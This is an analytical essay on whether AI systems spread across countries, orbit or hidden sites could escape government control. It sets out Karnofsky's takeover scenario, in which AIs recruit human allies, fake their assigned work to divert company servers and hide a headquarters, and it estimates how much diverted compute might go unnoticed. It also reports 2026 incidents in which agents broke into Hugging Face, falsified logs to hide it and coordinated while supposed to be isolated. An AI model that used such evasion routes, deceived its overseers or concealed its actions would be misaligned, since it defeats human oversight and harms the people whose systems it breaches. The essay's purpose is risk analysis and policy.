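Under Article VIII of the *Outer Space Treaty*, the state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Article VI makes states responsible for authorising and continually supervising private companies' activities in space. Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage a satellite causes if it launched the satellite, arranged the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. A country therefore has a financial reason not to launch a satellite that nobody supervises.

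Launching from abroad doesn't remove a company from its home state's authority. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission. The FCC found out, and Swarm agreed to pay $900,000.

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to one million data centre satellites. According to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX will lose the authorisation unless it has one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040. It also needs further approval before it puts any satellites above 600 kilometres.

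The FCC refused to carry out a full environmental review, partly because it now considers space activity to be outside American territory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, which cites Ars Technica. An American agency can therefore treat a satellite as outside the United States under environmental law and still decide how high it may fly.

Lasers might weaken the FCC's control, because its licensing powers cover radio. SpaceX's satellites will mainly communicate by laser, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), but Starmind also has radio links for backup and emergency commands. A network that used only lasers might avoid part of the FCC's licensing, but an American company would still need a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration.

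### What has flown

The plans are enormous, but the AI hardware in orbit is tiny.

| Project | In orbit, early December 2026 | Computing power in orbit | Filed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Starmind | Nothing | None | Up to 1 million satellites, first launch in late 2027 |
| Google Suncatcher | One satellite with four TPUs and about 1 kW of power | About 1 H100e at a time | Two linked satellites in 2027, later clusters of 81 |
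| Starcloud (United States) | One 60 kg satellite with five GPUs, including an H100 | At least 1 H100e | 88,000 satellites with 20 GW |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (China) | 12 satellites launched in 2025, eight in October 2026 | 2.5–25 H100e for the first 12 | 2,800 satellites by 2035 |

The range for China comes from conflicting claims. TRT World's *China's three-body solution* gives the first 12 satellites a total of 5 quadrillion operations per second, while Global Times' *Building computing power in space* gives 50 quadrillion. The conversion to H100e assumes that both figures refer to eight-bit operations. Excluding the eight newest Chinese satellites, whose capacity isn't public, the known total in orbit is therefore between about 5 and 30 H100e, compared with about 180 in one rack at Abilene.

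These satellites can run only small models, or run models slowly. Google's satellite ran its first prompt in October 2026, using the open-weight model Gemma 4 to generate a haiku. It can operate only one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). ADA Space ran Alibaba's Qwen3 in orbit in November 2025, and getting a response took less than two minutes in total, Xinhua's *From ground to orbit* (2026) reports. Starcloud's first satellite trained a small language model on Shakespeare's works, according to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026).

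SpaceX's design is far more powerful. Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts and have 110 square metres of radiators, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, each satellite could run about 300 H100e, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 5,000 satellites.

Heat may raise that number. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A radiator at 60°C gives off about 630 watts per square metre from each side. If 110 square metres is the area of one side, both sides together would shed about 140 kilowatts. The satellite would then have to run its radiators much hotter or use well under 250 kilowatts on average. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 9,000 satellites at 140 kilowatts each. SpaceX has just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit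 after more than seven years of launches.

When AI could run in orbit depends mostly on launch costs. Google thinks orbital AI could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram. They are now between $1,500 and $2,900, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*. SpaceX is counting on a much earlier start, and on 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

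### Who could stop a satellite?

The state that registered a satellite can order the company operating it to switch it off remotely, even though no police force can enter it. If the company refused, the state could shut down its ground stations or disconnect the satellite from the network that relays its data. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. Destroying thousands would be far harder and would fill the orbits with debris.

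A satellite network that lost its home state's support would also wear out. SpaceX designs Starlink satellites to last about five years, and nobody services them in orbit. If AI satellites last about as long, a state that blocked new launches would end the service within several years, even if it could not control the satellites already in orbit.

Few companies can launch and connect these satellites. SpaceX has both the rockets and the relay network, and its competitors depend on it. Google's satellite flew on a SpaceX rocket. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 but may struggle to book launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). Because SpaceX is a US company, the US government would have more control over an AI system on these satellites than over one in Malaysia, where it needs the host government's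 cooperation to enter a data centre. Chinese satellites give the Chinese government the same advantage.

An orbital service could still help its users get around their own government's restrictions. Iranians have used smuggled Starlink terminals to get online during government internet shutdowns. People in a country that had banned an AI model could likewise reach it by satellite, and to stop them, their government would have to find the terminals or persuade the state of registry to act.

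### Data embassies and special zones

A data embassy is a server room in another country that the host treats somewhat like an embassy. Estonia opened the first one in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. It keeps copies of important government databases there so the state could keep functioning after an attack or occupation. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and the equipment is immune from search and seizure.

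Bahrain extended a similar idea to private customers. Under a 2018 law, data that foreign customers store in Bahraini data centres can remain subject to the laws and courts of their home countries. This protects customers who trust their own government more than Bahrain's, but it does not let an AI company escape its home government, because the law helps that government reach the company's data.

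In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow three arrangements. A foreign government could have its own data centre under its own law, a company could run a data centre under the law of a country that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and an ordinary provider could keep its customers' data under a chosen country's law.

States usually give up only part of their authority over special economic zones. The Dubai International Financial Centre has its own commercial laws and courts, but the United Arab Emirates' criminal law still applies there.

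| Arrangement | Who may enter | Who may order a shutdown | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's site in Luxembourg | Estonia, or others with its consent | Estonia | End the agreement, or break it by cutting power or fibre |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | Bahraini authorities | Bahrain for the site, the customer's home state for its data | Close the site or cut its supplies |
| Foreign government's site under the Saudi draft | The foreign government, or others with its consent | The foreign government | End the agreement or cut supplies |
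| Dubai's financial zone | Emirati police | Emirati authorities, or the zone's courts in civil cases | Close the site, cut supplies or change the zone's law |

A promise not to enter also does not stop a third country from attacking. Bahrain's law could not protect customers who lost data there after the Iranian strikes of 2026.

Host states can also revoke a zone's privileges. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that allowed semi-autonomous zones, and investors built one called Próspera on the island of Roatán. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's developer has demanded almost $11 billion in arbitration, which may make Honduras hesitate but did not keep the law in force.

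### How a small host might behave

A small country could earn a lot from hosting AI. A 100-megawatt data centre with Abilene's chips would have about 124,000 H100e. At $15,000 each, they would bring in almost $1.9 billion a year in rent, and a 5% charge on that rent would give the host about $90 million. That is more than half the annual output of Nauru, a Pacific island country with about 12,000 people. Nauru's grid is far too small for such a site, so the operator would have to bring its own power plant, perhaps on a barge.

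Nauru has sold legal shelter before. In the 1990s it licensed about 400 shell banks, many of which handled Russian money. An international anti-money-laundering body blacklisted the country in 2000, and in December 2002 the US Treasury moved to cut it off from American banks. Nauru abolished the shell banks in 2003. Panama, which earns fees from one of the world's largest ship registers, gave way faster. It removed about 60 ships linked to Iran and Syria within months of the United States restoring sanctions on Iran in 2018.

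A host like these would probably welcome AI companies and ignore foreign complaints while they did it little harm. It might refuse the first requests to close a site, since giving in quickly would scare off other customers. But if a powerful country threatened its banks or trade, it would have good reason to expel one notorious customer to keep the rest. An AI operator could gain months or a few years this way, much longer than it needs to copy its weights elsewhere. Pressure works less well on a host that is already under heavy sanctions or has a powerful protector, but the operator would then depend on that host or its protector.

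## How many copies of an AI could run outside the main computing countries?

A country with 1% of the world's AI chips could run somewhere between tens of thousands and ten million copies of a large open-weight model, if it used the chips for nothing else. The estimate comes from a short formula:

copies = (chips available ÷ chips per replica) × sessions per replica

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. One percent of that is 200,000, about a third of what the main site in Johor has. If those 200,000 are all actual H100s, and each copy of a trillion-weight model needs 16 of them, they can run 12,500 copies.

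### Sessions per replica

The third number, sessions per replica, is much less certain because it depends on how slow an operator will let sessions get. Adding sessions to a replica raises its total output but slows each session down, which SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes as a balance between throughput and interactivity.

Some of the best published figures are for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights. It is smaller than the trillion-weight example, but its 8-bit version is still too big for one server with eight H100s, so it also needs 16 of them.

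The low estimate comes from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a test with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. When each user received 50 tokens per second, each chip handled 74 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' prices imply that this rate includes both prompt and answer tokens. On that basis, a user who receives 50 answer tokens per second also requires 400 prompt tokens per second, or about 450 in total, so 16 chips can serve 2.6 users at once.

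The high estimate comes from DeepSeek's service. In early 2025 the company produced 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, at 20–22 tokens per second for each session, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). That is about 93,000 sessions at any moment. DeepSeek was using an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips, so each server handled about 410 sessions and 16 chips handled about 820.

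These estimates differ by a factor of 300, partly because DeepSeek's users accepted less than half the speed and its system reused saved work for 56% of the input tokens. DeepSeek also pooled many servers, and Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains why that helps. DeepSeek's V3, which has the same design as R1, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, but different sessions need different weights, so a busy server has to read nearly all of them. If many servers divide the weights, each has fewer to read and more memory left for conversations. An isolated pair of servers would probably fall well short of 820 sessions.

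The maximum is higher than 820 sessions per server. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server on a cluster of 96 H100s, enough for over 1,000 sessions per server at DeepSeek's speed. But the prompts had only 2,000 tokens, and DeepSeek's figure is more realistic because it covers a full day of real traffic.

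R1 fits on one server if the chips are H200s, which have more memory than H100s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per chip under the same conditions, 13 times the H100's rate. That gives about 17 sessions per server, though a single server might do worse because some of the test runs used several. The high estimate is again DeepSeek's 410.

| Chips | Chips per replica | Replicas | Sessions per replica | Copies |
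|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s | 16 | 12,500 | 2.6–820 | 33,000–10 million |
| 200,000 H200s | 8 | 25,000 | 17–410 | 440,000–10 million |
| 750 H100s | 16 | 46 | 2.6–820 | 120–38,000 |
| 750 H200s | 8 | 93 | 17–410 | 1,600–38,000 |

A site with 750 H100s, just below the threshold in the American remote access rule, could run at least a hundred fast copies of a large model, or perhaps tens of thousands of slow ones.

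The world's computing power has roughly doubled since the end of 2025, so 1% of it would now support about twice as many copies as the first two rows show. Newer chips may increase the number further, depending on the work. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's inference index rates one Nvidia GB300 as equal to eight H200s for agents with very long contexts. In a test with Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached only about half its modelled throughput. For ordinary chat at 50 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* shows a gain of 1.8 times over the H200.

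### How much work a copy does

The slow copies at the top of the range may each get less done in an hour than a person does, although they can work all night. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* reports that GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 21 tokens per second, a copy that needed as many tokens would take between 80 minutes and 13 hours.

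Epoch AI used these token counts and an estimate of how fast people think to work out how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks AI can already do. Its median estimate for the roughly 480,000 H100e that OpenAI used for inference in 2025 was 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. At the same ratio, 200,000 H100e would match about 3 million workers, with a range of 170,000 to 125 million. This is consistent with the table but just as uncertain.

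A more recent paper, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many advanced chips companies could build. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the paper estimates that these chips could run 33–171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open ones. One percent of the chips could run between 330,000 and 1.7 million agents on the best models.

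### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky estimated a much larger population in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and need 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run the AI for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. For simplicity, he treated the AI as a single system from a single training run.

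Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy still looks reasonable. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-5 needs 100–600 billion operations per token and that chips run models at 5–30% of their theoretical speed. At 21 tokens per second, each session would use between 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second of chip capacity. His estimate is within that range, and would allow about 4 million copies to run on 200,000 H100s.

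Karnofsky's total is so large because he assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and no company is close to training on that scale. Colossus 2, running at 30% of its theoretical speed, would take about 36 years to do that many. Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to run only 160,000 copies for a year at the computing power Karnofsky assumes per copy. If human-level AI needs much less training than he assumed, its developer will probably have far fewer chips to run it on at first. Running 300 million copies at once, with the same computing power per copy, would need about three quarters of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

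Memory also matters more than his calculation suggests. He counted only arithmetic, but an H200 served R1 much better than an H100, which has the same arithmetic speed. The population he estimates also depends on the developer keeping its chips. Someone who stole the weights and took them abroad would have to find other chips.

### Few chips are free

Epoch AI estimates that installation takes one or two quarters, so only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating then.

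Most of these chips served someone other than the leading developers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic probably over 1 million and xAI 600,000–700,000, which together made up 20–30% of the operating total. With the AI labs at Google and Meta included, the share was probably still less than half. Epoch AI thinks the remaining chips probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and sound generators, biology research and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

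Nobody publishes a count of idle chips, but market evidence suggests there are few. By May 2026, chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a competitor for up to $15 billion a year. The low speeds at which chips run models are also a poor guide to spare capacity. A chip running at 10% of its theoretical speed is often waiting for data from memory, so it couldn't take on ten times as many sessions.

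A more realistic case therefore starts with far fewer chips. If 14 million H100e were operating and 18% of them were outside the United States and China, that would be about 2.5 million. An operator that rented 1% of these would have 25,000 H100e and pay about $380 million a year for them. This capacity could run about 1,600 replicas and between 4,000 and 1.3 million copies.

Long tasks would reduce the upper figure of 1.3 million copies. If conversations are ten times as long, the same memory holds about a tenth as many, which alone would cut the figure to 130,000. Epoch AI assumes agents with 262,000 tokens of context in its inference index, over 30 times as much as the prompts in SemiAnalysis' tests. Long reasoning also makes each session last longer, so copies complete fewer tasks each day.

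Karnofsky expected copies to earn money and rent more chips. Renting sixteen H100s costs about $660 a day, so 820 slow copies would each have to earn about 80 cents a day, while 2.6 fast copies would each have to earn about $250. Whether they could earn that much depends on what customers would pay, and many other copies of the same model would be competing for the same work.

### Running, adapting and training models

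A small site can easily run existing models, including recent ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months. An operator in a country with few chips can therefore have a nearly current model without stealing one, as long as developers keep publishing them. The operator would also get more from the same chips over time. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that drop comes from better chips, so a site that could not replace its hardware would not get the full benefit.

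Adapting a model also takes little computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out that updating a model on new data takes far less computing power than training from scratch on all the old data. R1, like V3, uses 37 billion weights per token, so training it on a billion new tokens (several thousand books) takes about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At 30% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s could do that in under ten minutes. A small site could therefore teach a model a new language or profession, or remove its safety training, though preparing the data and testing the result would take much longer than the training itself.

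Training a successor is much harder. The following times assume that the chips work together efficiently at 30% of their theoretical speed:

| Chips | Training run | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s | Apertus, Switzerland's 70-billion-weight model | 160 days |
| 25,000 H100s | Grok 4 | About a year |
| 200,000 H100s | Grok 4 | 47 days |

An operator with 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 could in principle repeat one of that year's leading training runs. The chips would need to be at one site or a few well-connected ones, and most of the AI copies running on them would have to stop during training. Colossus 2 has more than seven times as much computing power as those chips, so the leading developers could train much larger models in the same time.

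The final training run uses only part of the computing power needed to develop a model. OpenAI used about 56% of its computing power in 2025 for training and experiments, many of which never become products. Millions of copies could help with the research, but they would need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI also thinks the need to divide the work and combine the results could limit progress, even with that many virtual researchers. With 25,000 chips, an operator would usually do better to wait a few months for the next open-weight model than to spend a year training one that would be out of date by the time it was finished.

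## Would AI systems spread over many countries escape state control?

A few copies of an AI system could probably keep running somewhere even if most governments wanted to stop them. A large operation would need a state's protection, because it uses hundreds of megawatts of electricity and depends on new chips and people to repair the machines. The best-known argument that AI systems could still escape state control is about systems working against their own developers. It is harder for a system to escape that way than for a company to move its own model abroad.

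### Karnofsky's case for escape

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems with roughly human skills work together to overthrow humanity. He considers only whether they could succeed, leaving why they would try for later essays. He partly accepts the objection that people could switch off the servers. If the AIs' plans became obvious, he writes, humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, which would drastically reduce the AIs' numbers.

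The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

- **Human allies.** People would rent servers and buy property for the AIs, in response to deception, threats or promises. The site would officially belong to a person, so the authorities might find it hard to detect.
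- **Faked work.** AIs on a company's servers would appear to be doing their jobs while they used the machines for their own purposes.
- **Protected territory.** AIs that already operated drones and other weapons could defend a site themselves, or make a deal with a government to help them.

The AIs at the headquarters would then earn money, buy more computing power and develop weapons. Eventually people might hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs could also split up across many sites.

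Karnofsky doesn't think keeping human-level AI rare would help. Even if people ran it on only a tiny share of the world's chips, he argues, a single AI could hack into a few servers and recruit allies to rent many more. To an outsider, this might look like a trading firm buying computing time. He calls these details speculative. His main claim is that nobody should count on any particular way of stopping a large, coordinated population of AIs, including shutting down their servers.

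### How well do his premises hold up?

The world's AI chips are more scattered than Karnofsky assumes. The five largest sites have computing power equal to about 4.9 million H100 chips, or 12% of a world total of 40 million, and all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list probably have less than half of that total. Authority over the chips is much more concentrated, because the US government has authority over the land or the operator for more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power. It could therefore stop far more copies of an AI system by giving orders to a few companies than anyone could by attacking buildings.

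Such an order can stop one model quickly, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Stopping most AI at once would do much more economic harm, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that this harm grows as an economy comes to depend on AI. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.) Even a government with the authority to stop nearly every copy might hesitate for days if it didn't know which ones were dangerous.

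Smugglers have brought several hundred thousand H100e into China for money, and AIs with money could presumably hire similar people. But the smugglers were supplying a country where dealers could sell the chips openly, while the AIs' helpers would have to keep their machines secret for years and pay for electricity and repairs. Renting 20,000 H100e would cost about $300 million a year, and a new customer with that much money and no known business would attract attention.

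AIs could avoid paying rent by disguising their computing as legitimate work on a company's own servers, but the company would lose the computing time. If AIs diverted 5% of Colossus 2, or about 74,000 H100e, the lost time would be worth $1.1 billion a year. An owner with customers waiting for chips would probably investigate. A loss of 1%, or 15,000 H100e, might be mistaken for ordinary faults and poor scheduling, and could hold over 900 replicas of a trillion-weight model. The company would still control the building, so it could shut the AIs down once it found them.

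Karnofsky also believes that a large population of AIs could fit in a relatively small space, possibly underground. The estimate that 200,000 H100s could run 33,000 to 10 million copies supports his claim about the size of the population. But at Abilene's efficiency, a site with 200,000 H100e would need about 160 megawatts of IT power, and data centres become hard to spot only at much lower power levels. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long, and the site would still have to get rid of its heat.

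The site would need technicians too. If each chip fails once a year on average, as in Google's training simulation, a site with 20,000 chips would have about 55 failures a day, although restarting would fix many of them. Until robots can make the remaining repairs, every headquarters will depend on technicians who might quit or go to the police.

Karnofsky expects the headquarters to grow rapidly, but many ways of making money take time. A new drug needs trials, and a new machine needs prototypes and a factory. Software and financial trading could bring in money sooner, but someone or something would have to organise thousands of AI copies into useful teams. Even a rich headquarters would have to buy its chips from a handful of companies, and the largest sites take almost two years to build. Governments would probably have months or years to notice a big headquarters as a result.

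The scenario depends most on whether AIs coordinate with each other. If hidden AIs had 1% of the world's computing power, everyone else would have 99 times as much and could use their own AIs to search for the hidden ones. Karnofsky replies that this advantage disappears if the AIs people rely on are secretly working with the hidden ones. Whether they would do so depends on how developers train and test them, and can't be determined from where the chips are. If one company's model escaped while other companies' models remained trustworthy, governments would face a much smaller problem than the one he describes.

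Governments may also create an AI headquarters. Human-level AI would have great military value, so the United States and China might each build guarded research sites with their own power plants, isolated staff and protection against missiles. Such a site would already have most of what Karnofsky's AIs need. If the models inside stopped following orders, outsiders might not be able to tell, because the site would be as guarded and secret as before.

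### What the 2026 agent incidents show

AI agents have already reached computers their developers did not authorise them to use. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

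METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to overthrow humanity. Still, the attack supports Karnofsky's assumption that large groups of agents can coordinate without being told to.

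The incidents show that agents can act on computers far from the chips that run them, but not that the models themselves can move. As far as the public reports show, the models were running on hardware that OpenAI controlled, so it could stop the agents by shutting down its own systems. An agent that breaks into an ordinary web server may be able to read or change files there, but the server has far too little fast memory to run a large model.

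The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the agents had obtained their own weights and found free chips elsewhere, they could have copied themselves within minutes, and OpenAI might not have learned about it until about a week later. Securing the weights therefore matters more than being able to switch off the original quickly.

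### Can an AI choose its country as a company does?

A company can move its legal headquarters without moving a factory. In 2015 the medical device maker Medtronic moved its legal headquarters from the United States to Ireland, but its main offices stayed in Minnesota. The company could then benefit from a different tax system while most of its staff kept working in the same buildings.

An AI model can move to Ireland in minutes, but it can't do anything there until someone loads it onto chips, and a popular service needs enough chips to fill a factory. Because a model is not a legal person, it has no legal seat to move to another country. Its chips, contracts and bank accounts have to be in the name of a person or company, and courts can give orders to that person or company. Using a shell company would give AIs the company's legal flexibility, but the company would still have to deal with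 banks, tax inspectors and the police.

The comparison works better for a company that already has chips in many countries. If one country banned a model, Amazon could send requests to a neighbouring country within seconds. But the company's home government can limit this freedom. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that became law, American companies would have to put their new chips where the US government has authority over the land as well as the company.

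Governments have also cooperated, though slowly, to limit what companies gain by moving. The OECD began its project against profit shifting in 2013, and more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15% in 2021. The United States later won exemptions for its own multinationals. An AI agreement that took eight years would come too late, because several generations of models would have been released by then.

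### Four possible outcomes

Whether an AI system would find a haven depends on its size and on which governments want to stop it. The table gives the conditions for four outcomes. More than one outcome could occur at the same time, since a small system might be able to hide where a large one could not.

| Outcome | What must be true |
|---|---|
| No haven | Wherever there are enough chips, some government can find them, has power over them and wants to stop the system |
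| Many small hidden sites | People keep providing chips, electricity and money, and governments find the sites slowly or not at all |
| A haven under a protecting state | A government wants the system to run, has chips and engineers, and can withstand foreign pressure |
| Control by a few rival states | A few governments could stop almost any system together, but they disagree about which ones to stop |

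### No haven

A gigawatt site cannot be hidden or moved, so it already has no safe location unless a state protects it. A single server with eight GPUs would be about as hard to find as the Bitcoin miners that China has failed to eliminate.

To stop small systems too, governments would have to know where nearly every AI chip is. Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would inspect data centres, use cameras to check that the chips were still there, and make sure that nobody resold chips declared obsolete.

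Such a system could account for most chips, because so few companies make them, but the remainder would still be a problem. Nvidia will have shipped roughly 13 million GPUs of its Hopper and later generations by the end of 2026. If 0.1% of them disappeared, the missing 13,000 could run 800 to 1,600 copies of a strong open-weight model, at eight to 16 chips each. Even eight missing GPUs would therefore matter, unlike a few grams of missing uranium, which are no use to someone building a bomb.

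Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images would easily reveal undeclared data centres, but this is true only of large ones. Governments could find some of the small ones through electricity records and inspections, if they were willing to inspect thousands of ordinary server halls.

### Many small hidden sites

A system spread over many small sites would be hard to eliminate, because every copy has a full set of weights. If the police closed one site, the others could keep running and replace the lost copy as soon as they found more chips.

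An AI system spread over many countries could be exposed by its spending or by the people it relies on. Twenty sites with 20,000 H100e each would have about 1% of the world's AI computing power, and renting that much would cost around $6 billion a year. Banks and tax authorities already look for large unexplained payments. A single replica is far cheaper and easier to conceal, but a thousand replicas in different places would involve many landlords, technicians and shell companies, and any of the people involved could make a mistake or inform the police.

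Hidden sites would also fall behind if they couldn't buy new chips, though they could still download new open-weight models. Governments might therefore restrict the release of new weights. They could also trace payments, require cloud companies to check their customers more carefully, and protect the hospitals and banks that the system might attack.

How much this outcome matters depends on what each copy can do. Governments could probably tolerate a few hundred hidden copies of a model that commits ordinary fraud, but not even one copy of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an AI that copies itself to scattered data centres and steals money to fund itself, and think that letting a single powerful system loose could be enough for humans to lose control permanently. Their warning depends on the AI being far more capable than the people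 pursuing it, in which case the location of the chips would matter much less.

### A haven under a protecting state

A large AI system could best escape the control of foreign governments by having the protection of one government. Huawei's site at Horinger already has this kind of protection, since only China can shut it down without using force. Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs could make a deal with a government is therefore more plausible than his idea of a secret headquarters. A government might accept such a deal in return for money, weapons research or help against its enemies.

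The system would then depend on the state hosting and protecting it, which could cut off the electricity at any time. The site would be beyond the reach of every other state, but it would be beyond the host's reach only if the host lost control of the site or came to need the AI too badly to ever switch it off.

Few governments could offer this protection on a large scale. The United States and China have the chips and can resist most foreign pressure. The United Arab Emirates may soon have enough chips, but it relies on the United States for more. Heavily sanctioned countries such as North Korea have less to lose from defying the United States, though they presumably have very few AI chips. Other states could cut off supplies to a protected site, but the site might keep running for years without them, so a rival that feared it might consider sabotage.

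### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI powers already deter each other in this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A country that builds superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, may be able to dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the AI and endanger them. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that expects this has less reason to begin.

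Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions that a rival could take. It would start by spying on the developers and might then secretly interfere with training or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants would come next, followed by physical strikes and, in the worst case, a wider conflict. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

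Much of Hendrycks and colleagues' advice is about keeping these threats from starting a war. They say governments should make clear what they would do at each stage, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack sites that only serve ordinary users. Rivals could also set up joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable.

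Hendrycks and colleagues claim that data centres are vulnerable, and the Iranian attacks in the Gulf support this claim. They also hope that countries will not fortify their data centres, but the Emirates are now considering bunkers and scattered sites. If other countries also fortify theirs, the threat of sabotage will become less reliable.

Sabotage is also much more effective at stopping a model's training than at removing a finished model. Training a leading model requires a huge site or several linked ones, and an attack on any of them can cause long delays. After training, the owner can copy the weights to dozens of countries. An attacker would then have to hit every site that runs them and every disk that stores them, including those in neutral countries, because the owner could start again from a single surviving copy.

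The threat works only if the attacker can identify the target and the target has something to lose. It would do little against people running a few hidden servers, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues rely on controls over chips and weights to deal with terrorists and small outlaw states. Carrying out the threat against a nuclear power would be dangerous. The United States could probably destroy Horinger, but it would have to be very afraid of the AI there to risk a war with China.

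### Control by a few rival states

The world is currently closest to this outcome. The United States and China together have authority over either the land or the operator for roughly 91% of the world's AI computing power, counting the data centres that American companies run in third countries. The other 9% is about 3.7 million H100 equivalents, many of them in countries that depend on the United States for chips.

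The United States and China could therefore stop almost any large AI system if both wanted to, but neither could do it alone if the other objected. The United States has authority over far more chips, but a system that China protected would need only a small part of the computing power in China.

Suppose a Chinese company's model, running in data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Horinger, China, starts breaking into hospital computers in Ohio and Shanghai. If an American company owned the chips in Johor, the United States could order it to shut the model down there, and Malaysia could cut off the building's electricity. Only China could enter the data centre in Horinger. It would have a good reason to help, since hospitals in Shanghai were also under attack, but it might suspect that the Americans were exaggerating in order to shut down a competitor. To convince China, the United States might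 have to reveal how its intelligence agencies had traced the attack.

### Would the United States and China cooperate?

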